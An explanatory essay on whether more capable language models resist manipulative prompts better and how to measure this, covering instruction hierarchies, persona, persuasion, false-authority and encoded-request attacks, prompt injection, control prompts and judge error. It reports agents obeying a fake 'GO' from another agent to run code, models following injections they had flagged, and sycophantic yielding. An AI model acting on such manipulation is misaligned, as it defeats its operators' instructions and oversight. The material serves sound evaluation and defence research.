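# Whether more capable language models resist manipulative prompts better, and how to test it

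## What is being compared, and why the answer is not obvious

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies give these models written instructions, such as which product to answer questions about or which information to keep private. A manipulative prompt is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions, its values or correct factual claims without giving it a good reason to. Many people assume such prompts work less well on larger or more capable models. Some published comparisons support this, some show the opposite, and others show no clear relation.

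Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant's instructions contain a discount code so that it can confirm the code when a customer quotes it, but they forbid it to give the code out. A visitor claims, without proof, to be the developer who built the assistant and says he needs to see the code for a test. One model gives him the code and another declines. People often confuse whether capability predicts which model declines with whether capability is the reason it declines. A shop choosing between two models only needs to know whether capability predicts the refusal, but anyone who expects the problem to fade as models improve needs to know whether capability causes it.

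### How a model comes to follow instructions

A language model is first trained on a very large body of general text. The usual task at this stage is next-word prediction, as Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*. The model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right prediction more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers train it to do so in the next stage, called post-training. They train it on examples of good replies and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring rule grades them, and the procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Post-training also teaches the model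 to refuse some requests.

These layers can conflict. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced many failures of early chatbots to "competing objectives", where refusing a prompt goes against what the model learned from general text and from instruction training. The support assistant has a mild form of this conflict, since its training rewards both helping the visitor and following the shop's rules.

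When the visitor sends his message, the application assembles one text for the model from the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and any outside material the assistant has fetched, such as a product page. The application, not the visitor, labels each part with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks these sources. System messages come from OpenAI and outrank developer messages, which come from the company that built the application (here, the shop). Developer messages outrank user messages. Web pages, search results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked message grants it.

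Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write a ranking of this kind as a rule about sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies. Go through the sources from highest to lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets overlap;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they do not.

In the shop example, the developer's instruction allows only replies that leave out the code. If the visitor asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish without the code. If he asks for the code, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should follow the developer's instruction. His claim to be the developer doesn't change this, because it arrived in a user message, and the real developer could edit the developer message. A model that applied the rule faithfully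 would not need to work out whether he was lying.

But a model has to learn to apply the rule. It must read the labels, notice the conflict and judge what each instruction covers. For example, a reply that spells the code backwards follows the wording of the shop's rule but defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models do not fully match the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

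### Kinds of manipulative prompt

A persona prompt tells the model to be, or act as, someone with different rules. For example, the visitor might ask the assistant to play a shopkeeper who has no secrets from his customers. Framing keeps the same request but presents it differently, for example as fiction, as a hypothesis or as an expert's wish. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of adding that a request is for research. Putting a request into verse or a text encoding is an extreme case of framing, because it makes the wording unrecognisable without changing the request.

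The visitor who claims to be the developer is using social pressure. He claims authority he lacks rather than asking the model to play someone else. Users can also apply social pressure to change a model's factual answers rather than to get it to break rules. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested this by pressing models towards wrong answers with a user's stated belief, another person's testimonial and the offer of a bribe, and found that models gave way more often as the user sounded more certain. False authority seems to be a particular weakness. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models responded more to social cues of authority than to the official ranking of messages.

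Manipulative pressure can come from another model as well as from a person. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models found a way to leave messages for each other during a security test. One agent had ruled out unauthorised harm to real infrastructure in its written reasoning. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a made-up six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this for authorisation and ran the code.

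In prompt injection, someone with no authority over the task places instructions in material the model processes. Shayegani and colleagues imagine a dishonest seller who hides text in a product page so that a buyer's shopping assistant will recommend the product. In the support example, the hidden text might be in a customer review. The user never sees it and has done nothing wrong.

Much of the literature uses "jailbreak" for a manipulative prompt, usually from the user, that targets a model's safety rules. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) ranks instructions by their source and defines a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's, and an injection as a tool's output overriding the user's. This scheme covers most manipulative prompts, but it leaves out a user who insists that a false statement is true. That user isn't overriding a higher-ranked instruction,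 and a model that gives in fails in a different way, by abandoning something it had right.

### Size, capability, tier, age and safety training

"Bigger", "smarter", "newer" and "better trained" are different properties, and casual comparisons swap one for another.

| Property | Meaning | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Number of parameters | Public for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download; usually secret for commercial ones |
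| Capability | How well the model does on tasks unrelated to the manipulation | Measurable, but only relative to a stated benchmark or index |
| Capability tier | Place in one company's range, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | The label is public; what differs underneath mostly is not |
| Release date | When the developer made the model available | Public |
| Safety training | The part of post-training aimed at refusing and at resisting manipulation | Rarely public in any detail |

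Capability and safety work tend to increase together. A developer with a larger budget can afford more parameters, more data and more safety staff. Developers can also train later models against attacks published on earlier ones. And a company has the most reason to protect its most capable model, both in training and with safeguards, the systems around a model such as classifiers that block requests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with far fewer disallowed requests than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was more capable and had also gone through extensive safety training, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the two.

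*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) notes that Vicuna, an open model, is notably easier to break than the Llama 2 models of about the same scale and generation. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, injections succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the later GPT-5.4, as one might expect, but also more often than against GPT-5-Nano, the small model of GPT-5's own generation. Whether the better model resists better therefore depends on which pair one compares.

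### Why more capability might help, and why it might hurt

More capable models may resist manipulation better because they are more likely to recognize it. A capable model has a better chance of noticing that the "developer" has offered no proof, or that a product review should not contain orders. Over a long conversation, it should also keep better track of whose instructions count. Guo and colleagues note that following the ranking requires understanding subtle conflicts. Xander Davies, who tests models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recalls in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough that manipulation would stop working.

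Recognizing manipulation protects a model less than it might seem to, because the model can still be swayed by it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that commercial models spotted injected instructions most often and small models least, which fits the optimistic argument. Yet some models warned the user about an injection and followed it anyway. Robinson and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents a malicious adviser. The models could tell good advice from bad quite reliably when asked to put a value on the advised action, but the bad advice still lowered their performance. So the optimistic argument also requires models to act on what they notice, and it is not obvious that general capability makes them do so.

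More capable models may be easier to manipulate because they can understand more kinds of manipulative prompts. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes experiments from 2022, states that a model has to be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can inject one. Wei and colleagues saw this in 2023 with requests written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand the requests, but GPT-4 could, and it sometimes complied because its safety training did not extend to that form of text. Wei and colleagues called this "mismatched generalization", meaning that safety training is narrower than general training, and greater scale can widen the gap. A similar account may explain why smaller commercial models more often refused requests written as poems in *Adversarial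 Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), though that paper offers it only as a hypothesis.

*Silent Egress* (2026) gives another reason for the same prediction. It argues, without testing larger models, that better instruction following increases compliance with injected text, and that a perfect instruction follower would carry out an injection exactly as written. This argument wrongly treats all instructions as equal. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates following an instruction from knowing which instruction takes priority, and a model that was perfect at the second skill would ignore the injection. But real models can be good at one and poor at the other. The GPT-5 runs in *INFUSE* seem to be an example. The model often mistook injected instructions for a legitimate part of the task, carried them out, and finished the user's task as well.

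Models also differ in how competent they remain after a manipulation has worked. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, found that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of the company's stronger models much less than that of its weaker ones. Each success against a stronger model is therefore more useful to the attacker, but this does not mean that stronger models give in more often. That is measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the manipulation produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a small model that tries to obey but fails at the task can look as if it had resisted.

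Both predictions can be true at once. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, role-play prompts worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 mostly failed to decode the encoded requests that worked on GPT-4. Which model appeared more resistant would therefore have depended on whether a test used only role-play or only encoded requests.

### The possibility that training matters more

Perhaps capability matters little, and models resist what their developers have trained them to resist. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leans towards this view. The institute had thought that more capable systems might resist manipulation better even without extra safeguards, but it found no strong evidence of this and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Davies describes the capability trend in the same competition data as positive but small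 compared with the gains from targeted investment.

Guo and colleagues come closer to an experiment on this. They trained GPT-5-Mini further on conflicts between instructions, including a task about a secret PIN that closely resembles the discount code. The model's resistance rose clearly, while its score on a graduate-level science benchmark stayed about the same. Its size was also constant, which leaves the training as the explanation. Training can therefore raise resistance by itself, though capability may also have an effect.

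Capability and safety training may also work together. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models without safety training were not consistently harder to attack, but they learned more from each example when the researchers trained them against attacks. The attacks were mostly computed strings of odd text, not persuasion, so the result may not carry over to manipulative prompts. If it does, capability would improve resistance only when developers do the training, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two matters more.

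### Three ways to make the comparison

Researchers try to isolate the effect of size by comparing models within one open-weight family, meaning models from one developer that share a design and, as far as anyone knows, a training method. The parameter counts are public, and much else stays roughly constant. Results have differed by family. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), larger Gemma 3 models were fairly consistently easier to hijack, while the Qwen 3 models showed no such steady trend. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that injection success rose and then fell with size among Qwen 2.5 models. A family comparison can show what extra parameters do under one design and training method, but it is weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, which may be far larger and have had different post-training.

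Comparing one company's model tiers shows a buyer whether the expensive model is safer to put in front of the public. It doesn't show why, because the company may have varied size, data, post-training and safeguards all at once. The result also depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic's smallest tier, Haiku, was the least robust of its three tiers in the public injection contest reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), but it refused requests written as poems more consistently than the larger tiers did.

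The widest comparison takes many models from many developers and ranks them by a capability score. It can show whether capability predicts resistance across the market, and with enough models it can support a forecast. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to manipulate, and that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacking model. AISI, using a different benchmark and human attackers, found almost no correlation between capability and resistance. Developers also train their models differently, so one company's practices can distort the overall trend. Four early Llama models resisted manipulation far better than their capability scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attributed to heavy safety tuning. Later Llama releases lost this advantage.

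## Deciding what counts as resistance and scoring it

A raw attack success rate counts every time a model did what the attacker wanted, including times it would have done so without manipulation. Suppose a support assistant gives its discount code to 30% of visitors who ask for it and 32% of visitors who also pretend to be the developer. The pretence adds only 2 percentage points, so the 32% mostly reflects how readily the assistant gives out the code, rather than a weakness to false authority.

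*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the scoring must measure those quantities accurately. According to the summary in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the paper concludes that comparisons rarely meet these conditions.

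### Measuring the effect of the manipulation

To isolate the manipulation, a researcher also sends a control prompt, which matches the manipulative one in task, length and tone but leaves the manipulation out. For the pretend developer, the control could be an equally long message from a visitor who asks for the code and truthfully calls himself a customer. Researchers at the Wharton School used matched controls in their persuasion experiments. The quantity of interest is then:

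manipulation effect = rate of unwanted behaviour under the manipulative prompt − rate under its control prompt

For the leaky assistant above, the effect is 2 percentage points.

The model with the lower success rate can have the larger effect. Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, used GPT-5.1 to rewrite 300 harmful questions with six persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or offering a logical-sounding reason. They translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and tried them on five fairly small open-weight models. Three of the models also received the plain questions. In Hindi the average success rates were:

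| Model | Plain question | Persuasive version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 33.0% | 75.3% | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 78.3% | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 71.6% | 19.9 |

Persuasion succeeded less often against Gemma than against Qwen, but it raised Gemma's rate of answering harmful questions by more. The two effects differ by only four points, which could be chance, since each rate without persuasion was measured on 300 questions. Llama had the lowest rate under persuasion and the smallest effect, yet it answered more than half of the harmful questions without persuasion. A small manipulation effect doesn't make a model safe, so researchers need to publish the rates with and without persuasion.

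The plain questions are also an imperfect control because they are shorter than the persuasive versions and have no story around them. Some of the increase may therefore come from length or context. A rewrite can soften the request itself, and then the two prompts are no longer requests for the same thing.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

A model that already complies with nearly every control prompt has little room to get worse. Across the four Indian languages, persuasion raised compliance by 39.1 points for Qwen and 31.6 for Gemma but only 11.0 for Llama. Mondal and colleagues attribute Llama's small increase to this ceiling. The ceiling is clearest in questions about political lobbying. In Hindi, all three models answered between 97% and 100% of the plain versions, and the persuasive versions succeeded less often, at 84% to 88%.

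A control rate near 100% may also mean that some of the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had filed under forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. The benchmark still counts answers to the harmless prompts as successful attacks.

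The opposite problem is a floor. If two models never give out the code under either prompt, both effects are zero, even if a slightly stronger attack would work on only one of them. A test can only distinguish between models if its attacks sometimes succeed.

Even away from these limits, the ranking can depend on the scale. Suppose manipulation raises model A's rate from 2% to 10% and model B's from 40% to 55%. In percentage points, the effect on B is larger, 15 against 8. Statisticians often compare odds instead, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A's odds rise from 0.020 to 0.111, a factor of 5.4, while B's rise from 0.67 to 1.22, a factor of 1.8. The difference in log-odds is the logarithm of that factor, 1.69 for A and 0.61 for B, so A is more easily manipulated on this scale.

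Percentage points are useful to the shop owner, who wants to know how many extra codes the model will give out per hundred conversations because of the manipulation. Log-odds work better for a researcher comparing models with very different starting rates, because a rise from 2% to 10% may take manipulation as strong as a much bigger rise from near 50% would. Log-odds have no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite. If the two scales rank a pair of models differently, anyone claiming that one resists better needs to say which scale they used.

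### Ruling out other explanations

An attack can fail because the model did not understand it. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) found that TinyLlama, a very small model, was the most vulnerable of the models to direct requests, yet seemed to resist strongly when the request was hidden in a picture made of keyboard characters. Its replies were mostly meaningless phrases, which were scored as harmless. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) also found that elaborate attacks succeeded less often than direct requests against TinyLlama and two other weak model families. Newer commercial models also differ in what they can understand. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read some disguised requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

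Weak knowledge of a language may have a similar effect. Averaged over the five models in *IndicSafeEval*, persuasion succeeded 72.3% of the time in Hindi and 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn against reading the lower figure as better safety, because a model with poor Punjabi writes shorter and less coherent replies. Two further tests support this warning. On Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, an instruction to answer in English raised the success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. And when a model ranked Qwen's replies to the same prompts in the four languages, it rated the Punjabi reply least harmful about 95% of the time.

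Proficiency is probably not the whole explanation. Gemma answered 61% of the plain harmful questions in Punjabi but only 33% in Hindi, whereas weak Punjabi should have led it to answer fewer in Punjabi. Persuasion succeeded 68% of the time in Hindi and 23% in Punjabi against Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which has had much more training in Hindi. But the judge scored 55% of that model's Punjabi replies as clear refusals, not muddled answers. The model may have detected the harm, or it may refuse any prompt it can't process well.

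A researcher can test comprehension by putting a harmless request into the same disguise or language and asking the model to restate it. If the model can't, its failure to comply with a harmful version is no evidence of resistance.

To find out whether a model is refusing harm or just refusing, the researcher needs harmless requests too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent each request in plain text and again with its letters swapped for lookalike characters. On the disguised harmful requests the four models looked much the same, with refusal rates between 91% and 99%. The harmless requests separated them:

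| Model | Refused, harmful (disguised) | Refused, harmless (disguised) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 |

When requests were disguised this way, Llama no longer distinguished harmful ones from harmless ones, yet a test with only harmful requests would rank it first. Mistral refused 91% of the harmful requests in disguise but only 38% in plain text, so the higher figure makes it look far more careful than it is.

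Testing only harmful requests can also hide the benefit of training. Zhang and colleagues compared successive stages of Tülu 3's post-training, which all start from the same base weights. The refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance, but the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points.

The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences that left models refusing under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look unsafe, the same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

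A model may also resist by ignoring or refusing every instruction of a certain form. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting plain, readable requests into the message template that the attack used. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests with the template and 10% without it, so it was reacting mostly to the template rather than to the way the attack disguised requests. The template made almost no difference for Qwen.

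A prompt injection test needs a similar check. The shop could tell its assistant to follow the returns checklist in a particular document. An assistant that ignores every instruction in every document would pass the injection test but fail this check. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) similarly tested whether larger models that resisted misleading hints could still follow legitimate instructions.

A model that tries to obey a manipulative prompt but fails at the task has not resisted. To catch such cases, a researcher can have the rightful user request the same action, such as forwarding an email, and measure how often the model succeeds. Scoring attempts separately from outcomes also helps, because an attempt is better evidence of whether the manipulation worked, while the outcome better shows how much damage it did.

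Weaker models more often fail to understand a prompt or to carry out its instructions. A comparison that doesn't check for these failures will tend to make weaker models look more resistant than they are, and can hide a real advantage of more capable models.

### Turning replies into scores

Many replies fall between refusal and full compliance. The support assistant might give away half the code, or hint that it is the name of a season. Mondal and colleagues use a five-point scale on which 1 is a clear refusal, 3 is partial engagement and 5 is full compliance. They count only 4 and 5 as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, also puts partial compliance at 3 but counts it as harmful.

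Counting partial compliance as a successful attack can by itself reverse a ranking. In *IndicSafeEval*, 65.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies in Punjabi scored 4 or 5, against 73.5% of Qwen3-8B's, so Llama appears more resistant. But another 24.6% of Llama's replies scored 3, or partial compliance, compared with 9.4% of Qwen's. If these also count as successes, the rates become 89.7% for Llama and 82.9% for Qwen.

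Studies also differ in whether they measure success per attempt or per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model, but the first had 392 tries at each harmful request and the second had one scored try. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%. Two models' scores are comparable only if attackers had the same number of tries at each model and researchers combined the results in the same way.

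The judge can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. For the discount code, a rule can search each reply for the code. This costs little to run and is consistent, but it misses a code spelled backwards and wrongly flags a refusal that repeats a visitor's lucky guess. Rules do worse on open-ended answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B with a rule-based judge. With a judge that assessed the content, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, which reduced the gap between the models from 24 percentage points to 1.2.

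Human raters, who should not know which model or prompt produced a reply, can follow meaning and notice a hint, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Large studies therefore mostly use a language model as the judge, which introduces other errors. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their judges flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks. It was detecting the absence of a refusal, and they published no attack success rates from it.

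Changing the judge can reverse the apparent effect of capability. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the attack success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rate was 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

### Agreement between judges

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human ones. The share of matching labels can mislead, because two raters who both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

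κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that process audio, gives these counts for 500 replies:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
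| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The human and model labels match on 271 + 183 = 454 replies, so pₒ = 0.908. By chance, both labels would be "safe" in 0.628 × 0.548 = 0.344 of cases and "unsafe" in 0.372 × 0.452 = 0.168, so pₑ = 0.512. Kappa is therefore 0.396 / 0.488 ≈ 0.81, which most researchers would consider high.

Yet the judge called 45.2% of the replies unsafe, while the humans called only 37.2% unsafe. It wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe replies (14%) but missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones, and kappa doesn't show this bias. In *IndicSafeEval*, too, kappa ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 when raters only had to separate safe from unsafe, but the judge's success rates were 4 to 8 points above the human ones in every language. Those kappas also count a score of 3 as unsafe, while the published success rates count only scores of 4 or higher, so they validate a different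 cutoff.

### How judge error creates a difference between models

A lean in the judge would matter less if it were the same for every model. Let θ be the true success rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it flags by mistake. On average, the observed rate is:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

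If two models both truly give way in 10% of 1,000 manipulation attempts, a judge with 90% sensitivity on both will flag 90 of the 100 successful attempts on each. But its false-positive rate might be 5% on the first model's replies and 15% on the second's, perhaps because the second model tends to discuss a request at length before declining it. Of the 900 failed attempts on each model, the judge would then wrongly flag 45 for the first and 135 for the second. The observed rates would be 13.5% and 22.5%, and the nine-point gap would be due entirely to the judge's errors.

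A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make their attack success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is right 80% of the time on each system, and half the attacks on each succeed. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

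These differences occur with real judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more than 6,000 human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On direct requests, one widely used judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. Smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge overall, which complicates any comparison by size. However, the human raters saw only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, and these were difficult to judge. The judges would probably have done much better on a random sample, which would include many plain refusals.

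The more attempts a test allows, the more likely it is to produce a false positive. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its replies, independently, then 50 tries will produce at least one false success about 92% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates many variations and keeps the most harmful-looking reply had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

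With known error rates, a researcher can solve the equation for θ, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the two models above, this gives 0.085 / 0.85 and 0.075 / 0.75, both 10%. The correction has to use each model's own error rates. Applying the first model's rates to the second gives 0.175 / 0.85 ≈ 20.6%, and the false gap grows from 9 points to more than 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using the same error rates for two models reversed the sign of the difference between them, with apparently high confidence. The task was answering exam questions, not resisting manipulation, but the arithmetic is the same.

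Control prompts also help here. If the judge's error rates are the same on manipulated and control replies, its false positives add the same constant to both results, and subtracting one from the other removes that constant. Suppose both models actually give out the code 2% of the time under the control prompt, so the true manipulation effect is 8 points for each. The measured effects are then 6.8 and 6.0 points. Both are too small, but the false gap between the models has shrunk from 9 points to 0.8.

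The cancellation fails if the manipulation changes how replies read, as a persona prompt easily can when the model answers in character. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack. People therefore need to label a random sample of replies from every model under both the manipulative and the control prompts, including those the judge passed as safe. If they check only the flagged replies, they can estimate how many flags are false but not how many successful attacks the judge missed.

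## Testing persona, persuasion and pressure prompts

### Writing the prompts

A control prompt isolates the effect of a manipulation only if the two prompts differ in no other important way. If the visitor who falsely claims to have built the shop's assistant also mentions a deadline, and the customer in the control prompt does not, the researcher cannot tell whether the claim or the deadline made the assistant reveal the code.

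Even a carefully matched pair of prompts can measure something slightly different from what the researcher intended. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion techniques from social psychology would get GPT-4o mini to do things it tends to refuse, including a harmless request to call the user a jerk. In the authority pair, the user says someone assured him the model would help. That person is a famous AI developer in the persuasive version and a man with no knowledge of AI in the control. The model complied 72% of the time with the first and 32% with the second. The two messages match closely in length and tone, but the control also calls the man ignorant, which may itself lower compliance. The 40-point difference therefore compares high authority with low authority. A third version with an unnamed, undescribed person would show how much each contributes.

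Real manipulative prompts usually combine several features, and their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the assistant gives the code to 2% of visitors in the control condition, 5% of those who claim to be the developer, 6% of those who mention a deadline and 20% of those who do both. The claim adds 3 points and the deadline adds 4, so if the effects added up, the two together would produce 9%. The other 11 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. To measure it, the researcher has to test every combination of features, which is called a factorial design. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses this design to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It varies whether the user reveals a political identity, whether the user states an opinion and whether the model has a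 political persona, which makes eight conditions. The design can distinguish agreeing with the user's stated opinion from guessing what someone with the user's political identity would want to hear.

Each feature also needs to be tested in several wordings. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave Llama-2-13B various personalities through its system message and then ran the same jailbreak each time. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests with no personality and 6% with an agreeable one, but ten paraphrases of the agreeable personality averaged 18.4%. Testing only the original wording would have made agreeableness look protective. For each of the five personalities, the paraphrases averaged 6 to 17 points higher than the original, although the order of the five stayed the same.

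Wording that isn't meant to persuade can affect compliance just as much as wording that is. *Call Me A Jerk* used seven control prompts to request the same insult, one for each persuasion technique, and GPT-4o mini's compliance with them ranged from 2% to 90%. A thousand conversations with one prompt therefore give a precise estimate for that prompt but show little about how the model would respond to a differently worded one.

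### The Wharton persuasion experiments

The techniques come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the experiments, who groups them under seven principles. The 2025 study tested each principle with two requests, one for the insult and one for instructions for making a regulated anaesthetic. It ran 1,000 conversations with each persuasive prompt and each control prompt. Across the 28,000 conversations, compliance was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

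In the larger follow-up, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. They asked for help making six regulated substances. Three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types make 252 combinations, and 500 conversations for each make 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect varied widely by principle:

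| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model first agrees to something easier | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
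| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. That is strong evidence that ordinary persuasion still works on recent models from three companies.

The study by Meincke and colleagues is weaker evidence about which principles work best. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances, so incidental wording changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than any principle did. The study tested each principle with one pair of prompts, and Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking.

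Commitment had the largest effect but also the most loosely matched control. In the persuasive version, the model has already answered an easier request in full, while in the control the user asks the question straight away. The earlier exchange makes the conversation longer and gives the model an example of a full answer to copy. A control with an earlier answer on an unrelated topic would help separate these effects from commitment. The average increase across the other six principles is about 12 points.

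The researchers used a pilot test to choose one substance from each of six pharmacological categories, considering only substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This avoids floor and ceiling effects, but it means that 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with regulated drugs in general. The selection also makes the test hard to extend to a more capable model, which might refuse all six substances with or without persuasion, and choosing new substances to suit that model would make it a different test.

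A language model judged each reply as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance. According to a news report by Dolan (2026), *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the 35.3% covers compliance "in some capacity", which suggests that partial answers count. Two people also rated a random sample of 70 conversations, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at about 0.73. A correlation, like kappa, can be high even when the judge is consistently too lenient. The sample also has only about 23 conversations per model, too few to estimate the judge's error rates for each model well. These limits do little to weaken the finding that persuasion works, but they would matter for a claim that one of the three models resisted better than another.

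### What the persuasion results imply about capability

The 2026 experiment was not designed to test whether more capable models resist manipulation better. The researchers tested three models, all from their developers' smaller, cheaper tiers, and did not test those developers' larger models. Each model also came from a different developer, so any difference between them could have several explanations.

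Meincke and colleagues do contrast the 16-point effect with the roughly 40 points of their earlier study, and conclude that reasoning models are more resistant. But much else changed between the experiments. The 2025 paper also includes a pilot with GPT-4o, the larger sibling of GPT-4o mini, which makes a useful third column:
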